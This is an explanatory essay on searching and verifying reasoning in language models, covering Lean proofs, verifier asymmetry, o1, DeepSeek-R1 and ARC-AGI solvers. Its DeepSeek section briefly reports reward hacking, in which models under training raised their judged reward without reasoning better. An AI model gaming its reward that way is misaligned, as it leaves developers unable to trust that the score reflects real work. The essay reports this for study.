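# Can reasoning in ordinary language be searched and verified as well as reasoning in mathematics, code or Lean?

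## What does it mean to search and verify reasoning, and what makes a domain formal?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, which it learns to do from a very large body of human writing. On problems with several steps, the model tends to do better if it writes out some working before it commits to an answer. This working is called its chain of thought. *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a 2024 set of slides by Rush and Ritter, gives an example in which three baskets each hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas, a fourth holds two fewer of each, and the model has to find the total number of fruit. In its chain of thought, the model adds up one basket (38), multiplies by three (114), works out the fourth basket (32) and arrives at 146.

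To make models better at this, developers have them attempt problems many times and keep the attempts that pass a check. The verifier, which does the checking, can be a program, a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the result of the check is a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with a high reward more likely. For the fruit problem, the reward could be 1 if the final answer is 146 and 0 otherwise. A few lines of code can compute this reward by finding the last number in the text and comparing it with 146, without checking any of the reasoning.

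Most reasoning can't be checked against a known numerical answer. When a lawyer advises a client or a historian explains a war, the check is usually another person's judgment, which can be wrong. Whether search and verification can work in such cases depends on what does the searching and what the check covers, and both "search" and "formal" have several meanings.

### Four kinds of search

Searching here means producing alternatives and using some signal to choose among them or improve them. At least four procedures fit this definition.

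A model can revise its reasoning within a single chain. Suppose it reads "two fewer of each" as two fewer in all, writes 36 for the fourth basket and gets 150. If it then rereads the question, notices the mistake and corrects the total to 146, it has tried two alternatives within one text. Researchers at OpenAI call this backtracking. One of them, Hunter Lightman, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that he doubted he would ever see it from a program that only predicts the next piece of text, until he read o1's chains of thought. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. While revising, the model relies on its own assessment of what it has written so far, without an outside verifier.

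In sampling, the model answers the same question many times from scratch, producing a whole chain of reasoning each time, and a rule then picks one answer. Majority vote takes the most common final answer and needs no verifier. Best-of-N sampling uses a verifier to pick from N attempts. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A verifier that never errs would therefore succeed 89 per cent of the time, while picking one of the ten at random would succeed only 20 per cent of the time. Majority vote does well if the wrong answers differ from one another, but badly if half the attempts share the same mistake.

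It is also possible to branch step by step. In beam search the model proposes several candidates for the next step, a scoring rule ranks the partial chains, and only the best few go on to the following step. The difficulty is to score an argument that is not finished yet. Rush and Ritter describe one solution, the roll-out: let the model complete the partial chain N times and take the share of completions that end in a correct answer,

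value of a partial chain = (number of correct completions) / N.

This is expensive, and it needs a verifier for the final answer, so developers often train a second model to estimate the value directly. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, adds a reason to revisit neglected branches. It ranks each branch by

w/n + α √(ln n′ / n),

where n is the number of visits to the branch, w the number of those visits that ended in success, n′ the number of visits to the point from which it splits off, and α a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. A branch with few visits gets a large second term, and the search comes back to it even if its record so far is poor.

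Training also uses trial and error. In the simplest version, which Rush and Ritter label "Guess + Check", the model writes N chains for each problem, a verifier marks the final answers, and the developers train the model on the chains that passed. They then repeat the process with the updated model. The aim is to raise the probability of a correct answer, averaged over every chain the model might write. Nobody can list all of those chains, so the procedure samples them. Training changes the model, whereas revision, sampling and branching only use more computing power on the question at hand. This method needs the verifier only during training.

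These procedures can be combined. For example, a model can learn to revise its own chain of thought through trial and error in training, which is roughly how OpenAI describes o1. Rush and Ritter's slides offer four guesses about which combination OpenAI used.

### What a program can check

*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, a textbook by Avigad, de Moura and colleagues on the programming language Lean, distinguishes two ways a computer can support a mathematical claim: it can help find a proof, and it can verify a proof that someone else has found. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine the two, but it is known mainly for verifying proofs.

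A Lean user writes definitions, a statement and a proof. The proof usually consists of tactics, which are short commands such as "rewrite this expression using that equation". Lean expands them into a complete proof in which every inference appeals to an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel, which has no other job, then checks that proof. The *Lean Language Reference* explains that bugs in the tactics do not let false theorems through, because whatever the tactics produce must still pass the kernel. According to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a 2026 university course, the software around the kernel has tens of thousands of lines, and nobody needs to trust any of them to trust a proof that the kernel has accepted.

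The kernel could also contain errors. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, built a second complete checker, which runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can verify all of Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. This is a substantial cross-check, since Mathlib has about 283,000 theorems according to the 2026 lecture.

A domain is formal if a program can decide whether a candidate meets a precisely stated requirement. Informal reasoning is reasoning in ordinary language, with no fixed rules that a program could use to check each step. Informal reasoning can take place in a formal domain, because the reasoning, the answer and the checker can each be formal or informal.

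| Task | Reasoning | Answer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | Formal: each step obeys Lean's rules | Formal: a Lean statement with its proof | Formal: the kernel |
| Program with tests | Usually informal: notes on how the code should work | Formal: code | Formal: a program runs the tests |
| Competition problem with a numeric answer | Informal: working in words and symbols | Formal: a number | Formal: comparison with the known answer |
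| Written proof | Informal | Informal: the proof is the answer | Informal: a mathematician or a model reads it |
| Legal opinion | Informal | Informal: advice in prose | Informal: another lawyer, a model, perhaps a court |

Even in the top row, some of the reasoning may go unchecked. A model may plan a Lean proof in English before writing it, and the kernel checks only the proof.

Three of the five rows are mathematics, and no two of them have the same pattern, so being mathematics does not by itself make a domain formal. Rush and Ritter reproduce a problem from the American competition AIME in which the solver must find the remainder when a certain sum is divided by 1000. The answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program can check instantly. That check does not show whether the argument was sound, because a bad argument can end on the right number. If the instruction were "prove"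 instead of "find", the exact check would no longer be available, though the subject, language and difficulty might be just the same.

The exact check on a competition problem also requires that somebody has already solved it. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition problem that only someone with the answer can mark. Tests still work when a programmer faces a new task, whereas an answer key is useful for training and examinations but useless for a question that nobody has yet answered.

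### One theorem and three checks

*Lesson Three* (2012), a Bates College teaching handout, proves in English that the sum of two even numbers is even. Let m and n be even integers. By definition, m = 2j and n = 2k for some integers j and k. Then m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). Since j + k is an integer, m + n is twice an integer and therefore even.

This argument covers all of the infinitely many even integers. We accept it because a reader can follow each step and agree. The reader has to know that adding two integers always gives an integer, see that 2 is a common factor, and notice if a line is missing. This is easy for an argument this short, but readers miss things in one that runs to two hundred pages.

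The same handout gives a joke "proof" that 8675309 is prime, which reads in full: "Just ask Jenny." The number is prime, and a program can quickly confirm this by trying out divisors. The answer would therefore pass an exact check, even though the only reasoning given for it is a joke about a pop song.

Here is the even-number theorem in Lean, adapted from Avigad and colleagues with the letters changed to match the English proof.

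```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_sum {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The opening line defines n as even if there exists a k such that n = 2k. The theorem assumes that m and n are even, and names these assumptions hm and hn. The "match" line unpacks them into a number j with a proof hj that m = 2j, and a number k with a proof that n = 2k. The last line must then give a number whose double is m + n. It gives j + k, and proves that this works by rewriting m as 2j and n as 2k and applying the distributive law, which makes the two sides of the equation identical. If any of these pieces were missing, Lean would report an error. The author could temporarily silence the error with "sorry", a placeholder for an unwritten proof, which Lean flags.

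When the kernel accepts the proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file. The *Lean Language Reference* points out that what the statement means is a separate question. In this example, the Lean theorem is true but slightly weaker than the English one, because it covers only the natural numbers ("Nat" in Lean), while the English theorem covers all integers, including negative ones. The beginner's tutorial in ZIB's *tech getting started* (2024) proves the version for integers, and defines evenness as n = r + r instead of n = 2r. A person has to judge whether these definitions capture the ordinary notion of evenness, which anyone can do in this case.

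The remaining option is to test the claim by program.

```python
for m in range(0, 100, 2):
    for n in range(0, 100, 2):
        assert (m + n) % 2 == 0
```

This check goes through the fifty even numbers from 0 to 98 in every pairing, 2,500 in all, and stops if any sum leaves a remainder when divided by 2. No sum does, which establishes the claim exactly, but only for those 2,500 pairs. The claim "the sum of two even numbers is less than 200" passes the same 2,500 tests and fails at 100 + 100. Software tests have the same limit, so a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

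Suppose a contract obliges a supplier to deliver "within a reasonable time", and a lawyer concludes that a court would allow six weeks. The argument may rely on the wording of the clause, the habits of the trade and the way judges have treated similar contracts. A competent opponent could challenge each step, and no rule settles whether an earlier case is similar enough to count. Writing the claim in Lean would not help, because all the difficulty would move into the definition of "reasonable". A court ruling would settle the matter for that one dispute, but the parties may never go to court. Unlike the legal opinion, the written proof is something that somebody could in principle translate into Lean, given time, because nearly all conventional methods of proof reduce to a small set of axioms and rules, as Avigad and colleagues note.

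### Why checking can be easier than producing

Search pays off when a good candidate is hard to produce and easy to recognise. Noam Brown, another of the o1 researchers in the Sequoia Capital interview, calls this a "generator verifier gap" and illustrates it with two puzzles. A Sudoku takes a long time to fill in, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. With enough time, one could go through the possibilities and stop at the right one. The capital of Bhutan is different. A person who does not know it can think for two years and be no closer, because a wrong name looks as plausible as the right one. (Brown admitted that he did not know it himself.)

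In the Bhutan example, a verifier with an atlas can check a proposed capital in seconds. The gap between solving and checking therefore depends on both the question and what the verifier has available. The AI researcher Jason Wei emphasizes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that preparation can widen this gap. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare the reader from going through code line by line.

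Brown's spectrum runs from problems that are much easier to check than to solve to problems where the two are equally hard. Wei's example of near-equality is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Wei also extends the range to tasks that are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A good deal of informal reasoning seems to belong in this last group, though how much is disputed. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the belief that solutions are generally easy to verify, and treats this belief as the main point on which its author disagrees with him.

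Wei derives what he calls verifier's law from the asymmetry: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on.

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
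- The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting right from wrong.

Wei reasons that a model learns most when training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information. That is plausible, and it explains why mathematics and code came first. But the essay offers little evidence for a law. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which makes the benchmarks a selected sample. Tasks that are hard to verify hardly appear in it, so we can't use it to judge how well AI would do on them.

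Some of the properties are also harder to satisfy than they sound. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, but this check is noisy because a layperson can see that photographs load and still miss a security hole or a fault that appears only under heavy traffic. Lean's verdicts have very little noise, but its kernel only accepts or rejects. If a thousand attempts at a hard theorem all fail, they all get a reward of 0, and training can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Brown mentions in the interview that one could in theory try every possible Lean proof until the right one turned up, though that would take a perfect verifier and an absurd amount of time. Wei's best case is a problem such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, where each valid packing has a size and a slightly better attempt earns a slightly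 better score.

The legal opinion about the six weeks does poorly on nearly all of these criteria, including agreement on what a good answer is. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, still predicts that documents of all kinds will come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified, much as mathematicians already use Lean and programmers use tests. His sample list includes the accuracy of the factual claims and the novelty of the central idea. No kernel can check either property, and his scheme uses Claude, Gemini and GPT as the checkers.

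## Was o1 the first public system to search over reasoning in ordinary language?

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The next day ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, published its own results. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the most important thing about o1 was that it showed "a working example of applying [chain-of-thought] reasoning search to informal language", as opposed to "formal languages like math, code, or Lean".

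The post does not call o1 the first such example. The same month, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, described o1 in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* as "the first product that is searching over text in a large-scale deployment". This claim is limited to products in wide use, so it does not rule out earlier research. By December he had changed his mind about whether o1 searches when it answers a question.

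### What ARC Prize measured

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize gave o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini the same prompt it had used for older models. ARC Prize publishes one set of puzzles and holds back another, the semi-private set, so that those puzzles are less likely to be in a model's training data.

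| Model | Minutes per task | Semi-private tasks | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.2 | 18% | 21.2% |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 14% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.5% | 8% |

o1-preview did far better than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. But it only matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public tasks, and it took fourteen times as long over each one. The semi-private set has 100 tasks, so the gap between 18 and 14 per cent there amounts to about four puzzles. These scores alone would hardly have suggested that o1 was doing something new, and the claim rested mostly on what OpenAI had announced.

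ARC Prize had had the models for about a day and said it was guessing at how they worked. It thought OpenAI had probably rewarded chains of thought using exact verification in mathematics and code, and human labels in informal areas such as planning. It also speculated that o1 has some kind of critic that judges its reasoning as it answers, and that OpenAI applies "search or backtracking" to the text. Backtracking happens within a single chain, whereas a tree search keeps several open at once.

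### Does o1 search?

The evidence is best for revision within a single chain. OpenAI says in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one fails. OpenAI hides the full chains from users, but it published a few as examples, and Rush and Ritter reproduce passages from them. In one about polynomials, the model multiplies out some terms, writes "Wait, actually, this may not help us directly" and turns to another method. In another, it has to choose the right ending for an English sentence, and after the first option it writes, "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." Because OpenAI picked these examples, they show that o1 sometimes revises, but not how often it does or how often revising helps.

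Noam Brown recalls in the Sequoia Capital interview that the o1 team had long discussed how to get the model to backtrack and correct itself. When they tried letting it think for longer as a baseline, it began to do both almost on its own.

OpenAI also sampled whole chains, at least in its tests. On the 2024 AIME exams, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent with one chain per problem. A majority vote over 64 chains raised this to 83 per cent. OpenAI then had o1 write 1,000 chains per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, a model trained to tell good attempts from bad ones, which raised the score to 93 per cent. OpenAI used the answer key only to mark the final answers, not to choose among the chains.

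For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and had it write many candidate programs for each problem. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem, which OpenAI chose using the public test cases, tests the model had written, and a learned scoring function. The model scored 213 points this way, compared with 156 if the 50 had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any selection beyond the contest's own marking. The model could evidently write many good programs that the selection procedure failed to pick out.

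OpenAI did search over o1's chains of thought, in the sense of sampling many and choosing one. That does not mean ChatGPT did this whenever somebody asked o1 a question. People argued about the ordinary product, and in particular wondered whether it branched step by step.

In September, Lambert guessed that o1 does search, writing several candidates for each step of its reasoning, rating them and continuing from the best. His evidence was indirect. OpenAI had published a chart in which accuracy rises with the computing power spent on answering. This suggested that its engineers could adjust that amount, and changing the number of candidates would be a natural way to do so. o1-preview also cost $60 per million tokens of output (tokens are the small pieces in which a model writes text). Lambert found this very expensive for a model that he thought no larger than GPT-4o, and he inferred that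 it was using extra computing for something such as search. He also noted, as evidence against his guess, that an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 is a "model" and "not a system".

Three months later, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Lambert argued the opposite. He pointed out that the chart could be made without a dial, by running the model many times on each question, grouping the attempts by the length of their chains, and plotting each group's accuracy. He also doubted that step-by-step branching could work well in prose, because it is unclear how a model would reliably write one step at a time and get each one verified. And he had seen something like o1's behaviour in his own work. When his group trained Tulu 3 with rewards only for correct outcomes, and kept training for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait,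 let me check that" several times in one chain. On this view, the search happens during training, and o1 answers a question by writing one long chain.

This was still an inference about a closed system, and Lambert supposed that OpenAI used other models to judge parts of the reasoning during training. But people at OpenAI have supported the simpler account. When the company announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, its researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 is "“just” a LLM trained with reinforcement learning" (quoted in *o3 oh my*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports him as saying the same of the o models in general. In a later comment on Interconnects, a writer who is evidently Lambert says that many OpenAI people gave him "a nod of approval" for retracting his first post. That comment is hearsay, and McAleese's brief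 remark describes the model without ruling out extra software around it. Still, he was in a position to know, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have said publicly that o1 branches.

ARC Prize moved in the same direction. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1*, which ARC Prize published in January 2025, compared o1 with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and with o3-preview, the early version of o3 that ARC Prize had tested. The scores are for the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the version of the puzzles in use at the time.

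| System | Score | ARC Prize's label | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | no search | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | no search | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5% | no search | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium | 31% | no search | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high | 35% | no search | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, low | 75.7% | search + sampling | 335,000 | $20 |
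| o3-preview, high | 87.5% | search + sampling | 57 million | $3,400 |

ARC Prize uses "search" here to mean developing several candidates for each step in parallel, and "sampling" to mean writing several whole chains. Its "no search" label therefore means that o1 doesn't branch, though o1 could still revise its reasoning. Four months earlier, ARC Prize had called o1 a working example of search. ARC Prize admits in the post that it had to speculate because of the secrecy around o1 and o3, so the labels are guesses too.

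ARC Prize tested o3-preview with 6 samples per task in one setting and 1,024 in the other. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, conjectured that o3 also searches for a "natural language program", a chain of thought that describes the steps needed to solve the puzzle, and that an evaluator model guides the search. He cited the enormous number of tokens as a sign of many explored paths. But the tokens in the table average about 56,000 per sample in both settings, and ARC Prize's runs on the public tasks used fewer. o1 could use 22,000 on one puzzle, so a single long chain per sample would account for the total. Each sample could still contain a small tree search, but the token counts can be explained without one.

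OpenAI attributes the jump to more training of the same kind. Its *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* says o3 used ten times more computing power in both reinforcement learning and reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released to the public was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested, so no one outside the company can now check this explanation.

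### What came before o1

If sampling chains of reasoning and choosing one counts as search, OpenAI had already done it with prose in 2021, three years before o1. Rush and Ritter trace this line of work back to Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who had a model write many worked solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a second model to judge which were correct. The highest-rated solution became the answer. OpenAI used the same design with a much stronger model in 2024, when it ranked 1,000 chains from o1 with a learned scoring function.

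In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over chains of thought, which they called self-consistency. The method searches over whole chains and chooses the most common final answer. They tested it on common-sense questions as well as arithmetic, so some of the reasoning was informal in subject as well as wording, though the answers were still short enough to count votes on.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) went further and branched in prose. In its creative writing task, the model received four unrelated sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. It first proposed five plans in ordinary English and voted several times on which was best. Then it wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. The model chose by its own judgment, with no right answer to compare against. In a blind comparison, readers drawn from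 the paper's own authors preferred the result to a passage from a single chain of thought about twice as often as the reverse. The experiment was small and its measure of success was subjective, but it is a public, working example of search over informal language. In one respect it is a purer example than o1, because neither the task nor the checker was formal.

Researchers had also trained models on the results of a search. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) used guess and check, training only on the chains that reached the right answer. *Stream of Search* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) came closest to what o1 seems to do. It trained a model on records of tree searches, each written out as one continuous text with its wrong turns and backtracking, so that the model learned to search by writing. But the model first learned from searches that another program had carried out. Rush and Ritter list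 "limited empirical evidence" as the weakness of this approach. They also note that nothing showed that the simpler approach of training on successful chains would teach a model to correct itself or plan.

o1 supplied that missing evidence. If OpenAI's account is right, a model learned to revise its own reasoning through reinforcement learning on a large scale, and did so well enough to raise an exam score from 12 to 74 per cent with one chain per problem. Brown adds in the Sequoia Capital interview that earlier ways of letting an AI think for longer were tied to particular domains. Monte Carlo tree search worked for Go, for example, but not for poker, on which he had done his early research. o1 could spend extra time on anything that a user might type. McAleese claims only this much when he calls o1 "the first large reasoning model", and *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* likewise credits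 o1 with pioneering reinforcement learning on lines of reasoning.

### How informal is the reasoning?

DeepSeek's two models are easier to study than o1, because OpenAI hides o1's chains of thought and says little about its rewards. DeepSeek released both models in January 2025 with their weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues.

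R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. In training it wrote 16 chains for each question, and two fixed rules set the reward. One rule concerned accuracy. In mathematics a program compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. The other rule gave credit for putting the reasoning between markers, separate from the answer. No rule looked at whether the reasoning made sense. Each attempt then received a score relative to the other attempts at the same question,

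advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati stresses this last case in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all*. The method needs a model that can already guess right some of the time, which V3-Base could.

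R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7 per cent. Its chains of reasoning also grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. In one example in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model stops halfway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts to reconsider its steps. Nobody had shown it how to do this, so revision can evidently arise from rewards on final answers alone, as Lambert had argued about o1 a month earlier.

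DeepSeek had tried more elaborate methods and given them up. The first was a process reward, which is given for each step of the reasoning, while an outcome reward is given for the final answer. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step is correct. Using a model as the judge led to reward hacking, in which the model under training raises its reward without reasoning any better, and the judge then needs retraining. The second method was Monte Carlo tree search, which did not produce steady improvement because DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to score unfinished chains.

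Both failures have to do with ordinary language. In Go, moves are definite and each position allows a limited number of them. In Lean, proof steps are also definite, and the software can immediately reject an illegal one. A sentence in an argument isn't a definite step, and software can't immediately reject an invalid one. Rush and Ritter describe the number of possible "moves" in language as nearly infinite. However, these failures were one company's attempts early in a project. They show that a strong reasoning model can do without step rewards or tree search, but they don't prove that these methods can't work in prose.

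R1-Zero and R1 scored 14 and 15.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, not far below o1's 20.5 per cent on its low setting, which used a similar number of tokens. o1 did much better on its high setting, with 35 per cent. Even so, DeepSeek's result removes most of the reason to think that behaviour like o1's must come from a tree search.

The chains were more or less in ordinary language. R1-Zero's were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks. ARC Prize suggests that a model trained purely by reinforcement learning could develop a private language, although it found little or no incoherence in R1-Zero's text in its own tests on the puzzles.

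R1-Zero learned to reason entirely from exact checks on final answers and programs. R1 also had to learn to write and to answer general questions, and for these DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers in which its older model V3 had picked the better one. This informal checker judged only how helpful the final text was, not the reasoning before it. DeepSeek used such preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* says that a dependable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on them remains an open problem.

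OpenAI may have solved this better, and o1's rewards may have included more than mathematics and code. But o1-preview's results look similar, with large gains in mathematics and code, while human judges did not prefer it to GPT-4o on some natural language tasks. ARC Prize said that models need human-labelled examples to reason well across domains.

### The claim, word by word

Cobbe and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all searched over reasoning in ordinary language before o1. But o1 was probably the first widely available model that had learned, through large-scale reinforcement learning, to revise its own chain of thought.

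o1-preview was public in the sense that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use it, but nobody outside OpenAI could read its full chains of reasoning or inspect its training. DeepSeek made both possible for a model of this kind four months later.

The word "working" is fair for mathematics and programming, where the gains were too large to dismiss. The ARC-AGI results of September 2024 alone would not have justified it.

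"Search" accurately describes how o1 revises its chain of thought, the trial and error of its training, and the sampling in OpenAI's own tests. But o1 probably does not search in the sense many readers assumed, with software exploring a tree of alternatives while the user waits. Lambert and ARC Prize both started close to that reading and moved away from it, and the few statements from inside OpenAI also suggest it is wrong.

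"Informal" describes what o1 writes between the question and the answer. ARC Prize's contrast with "math, code, or Lean" obscures this, because o1 did its most impressive work on mathematics and code while reasoning in prose. Its published results come mainly from tasks whose answers a program can check, as it can for the ARC-AGI puzzles. o1 therefore publicly demonstrated a search through informal reasoning towards answers that mostly had an exact check. Its release offered little evidence about the harder case of Yao and colleagues' creative-writing task, where the checker was as informal as the text.

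## When the answer can be checked exactly, does it matter whether candidates are in English or in code?

ARC-AGI, the set of puzzles on which ARC Prize tested o1, also allows a fairly direct comparison between English and code. Several people have built systems that search for the rule behind a puzzle. Some systems write the rule as a Python program and others as instructions in English, but both kinds of rule are checked in the same way.

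### What the example grids can check

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. A task typically has three example pairs, each with an input grid and its correct output grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours, which software stores as the digits 0 to 9. The solver also receives at least one test input and has two attempts at the output for each. An attempt counts only if every cell is right.

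The solver can't check a guessed test grid, because it doesn't have the answer. It can, however, try out a rule on the example inputs, since it has the correct outputs for those. Suppose the rule is to mirror the grid from left to right. In English, this could be "Reverse the order of the cells in each row." In Python it is:

```python
def transform(grid):
    return [row[::-1] for row in grid]
```

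Whether a candidate is written in English or in code, it leads to an output grid for each example, and a program can compare that grid with the correct one cell by cell. The answer and the checker are therefore formal in both cases, even when the candidate is not.

The check is exact for the examples, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer on the test input. Suppose that in every example grid the bottom half is a mirror image of the top half. Rotating these grids by 180 degrees gives the same result as mirroring them left to right, so both rules pass. If the test grid lacks this symmetry, the two rules give different answers and at least one of them is wrong. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a case from ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the test that ARC Prize released in 2025. All three examples have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test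 input has a yellow line that stops short of the edge, and another has a green line with the pattern to its right. A program that looks for a red line would get all the examples right and both of these wrong.

### Berman's two systems

Two systems from 2024 used language models to write candidate rules in Python. In June, Ryan Greenblatt scored 43 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 by having GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 programs per task. This cost $40,000 in total, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. In December, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6 per cent for $2,900, with at most 500 programs per task.

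*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a method that Berman compares to biological evolution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first reasons about the puzzle in writing and then produces a Python function. The system runs each function on the example inputs and ranks the functions by how many grids they get entirely right, then by how many cells they get right in the other grids. The model revises the best functions to produce a new generation. This continues until a function gets all the examples right or the system reaches its limit of four generations. The system then runs the two best functions on the test input and submits their outputs.

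Counting cells lets the search distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which Lean's kernel can't do. But ranking by score can also discard a useful candidate. If thirty functions solve the first two examples and only one other function solves the third, the top ten will all fail the third. Berman therefore also gave the model several parents in one prompt, including, for each example, at least one that solved it, and asked the model to combine them.

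He tested the value of revision on 60 training puzzles, with 200 model calls for each puzzle. Writing 200 functions at once solved 42 puzzles. Writing 50 and then revising earlier attempts in three more generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be luck. But the first 50 functions had solved only 26 puzzles, so revising old attempts was at least about as useful as making 150 new ones.

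ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) confirms Berman's score of 53.6 per cent, nearly four times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score without search.

In September 2025 Berman kept the evolutionary design but replaced the Python functions with English instructions. He explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the rules in ARC-AGI-2 are often too complex to express neatly in code. In the task with the dividing line, for example, a person can follow "continue the pattern on the other side of the line" whatever the line's colour or length, but a programmer has to define what counts as a line and as a pattern.

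The new system used Grok 4, a model from xAI, and worked in up to three rounds:

1. Grok 4 writes 30 sets of instructions, and the system scores each on the examples.
2. If none is perfect, Grok 4 revises each of the best five separately. It sees the grids that the instructions led to, the correct grids, and a marked-up comparison of the two.
3. If there is still no perfect candidate, the best five go into a single prompt, and Grok 4 writes five new sets that try to combine their strengths.

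The system makes at most 40 candidates per task. It scored 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the highest ARC-AGI-2 score at the time. The improvement from 53.6 to 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 does not show that English is better than Python, because Berman also changed the model. Grok 4 scores 66.7 per cent without any search, which is more than his 2024 system did.

A computer can run a Python function directly, but it needs a language model to follow English instructions. In Berman's system, another instance of Grok 4 reads the instructions and applies them to each example input. The comparison with the correct grid is still exact, but the model can make mistakes when producing its own grid. If it applies correct instructions accurately to nine grids out of ten, it will get every grid right in a task with three examples only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), so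 a correct rule will look faulty in more than a quarter of cases. The model can also make a mistake when it applies the rule to the test input.

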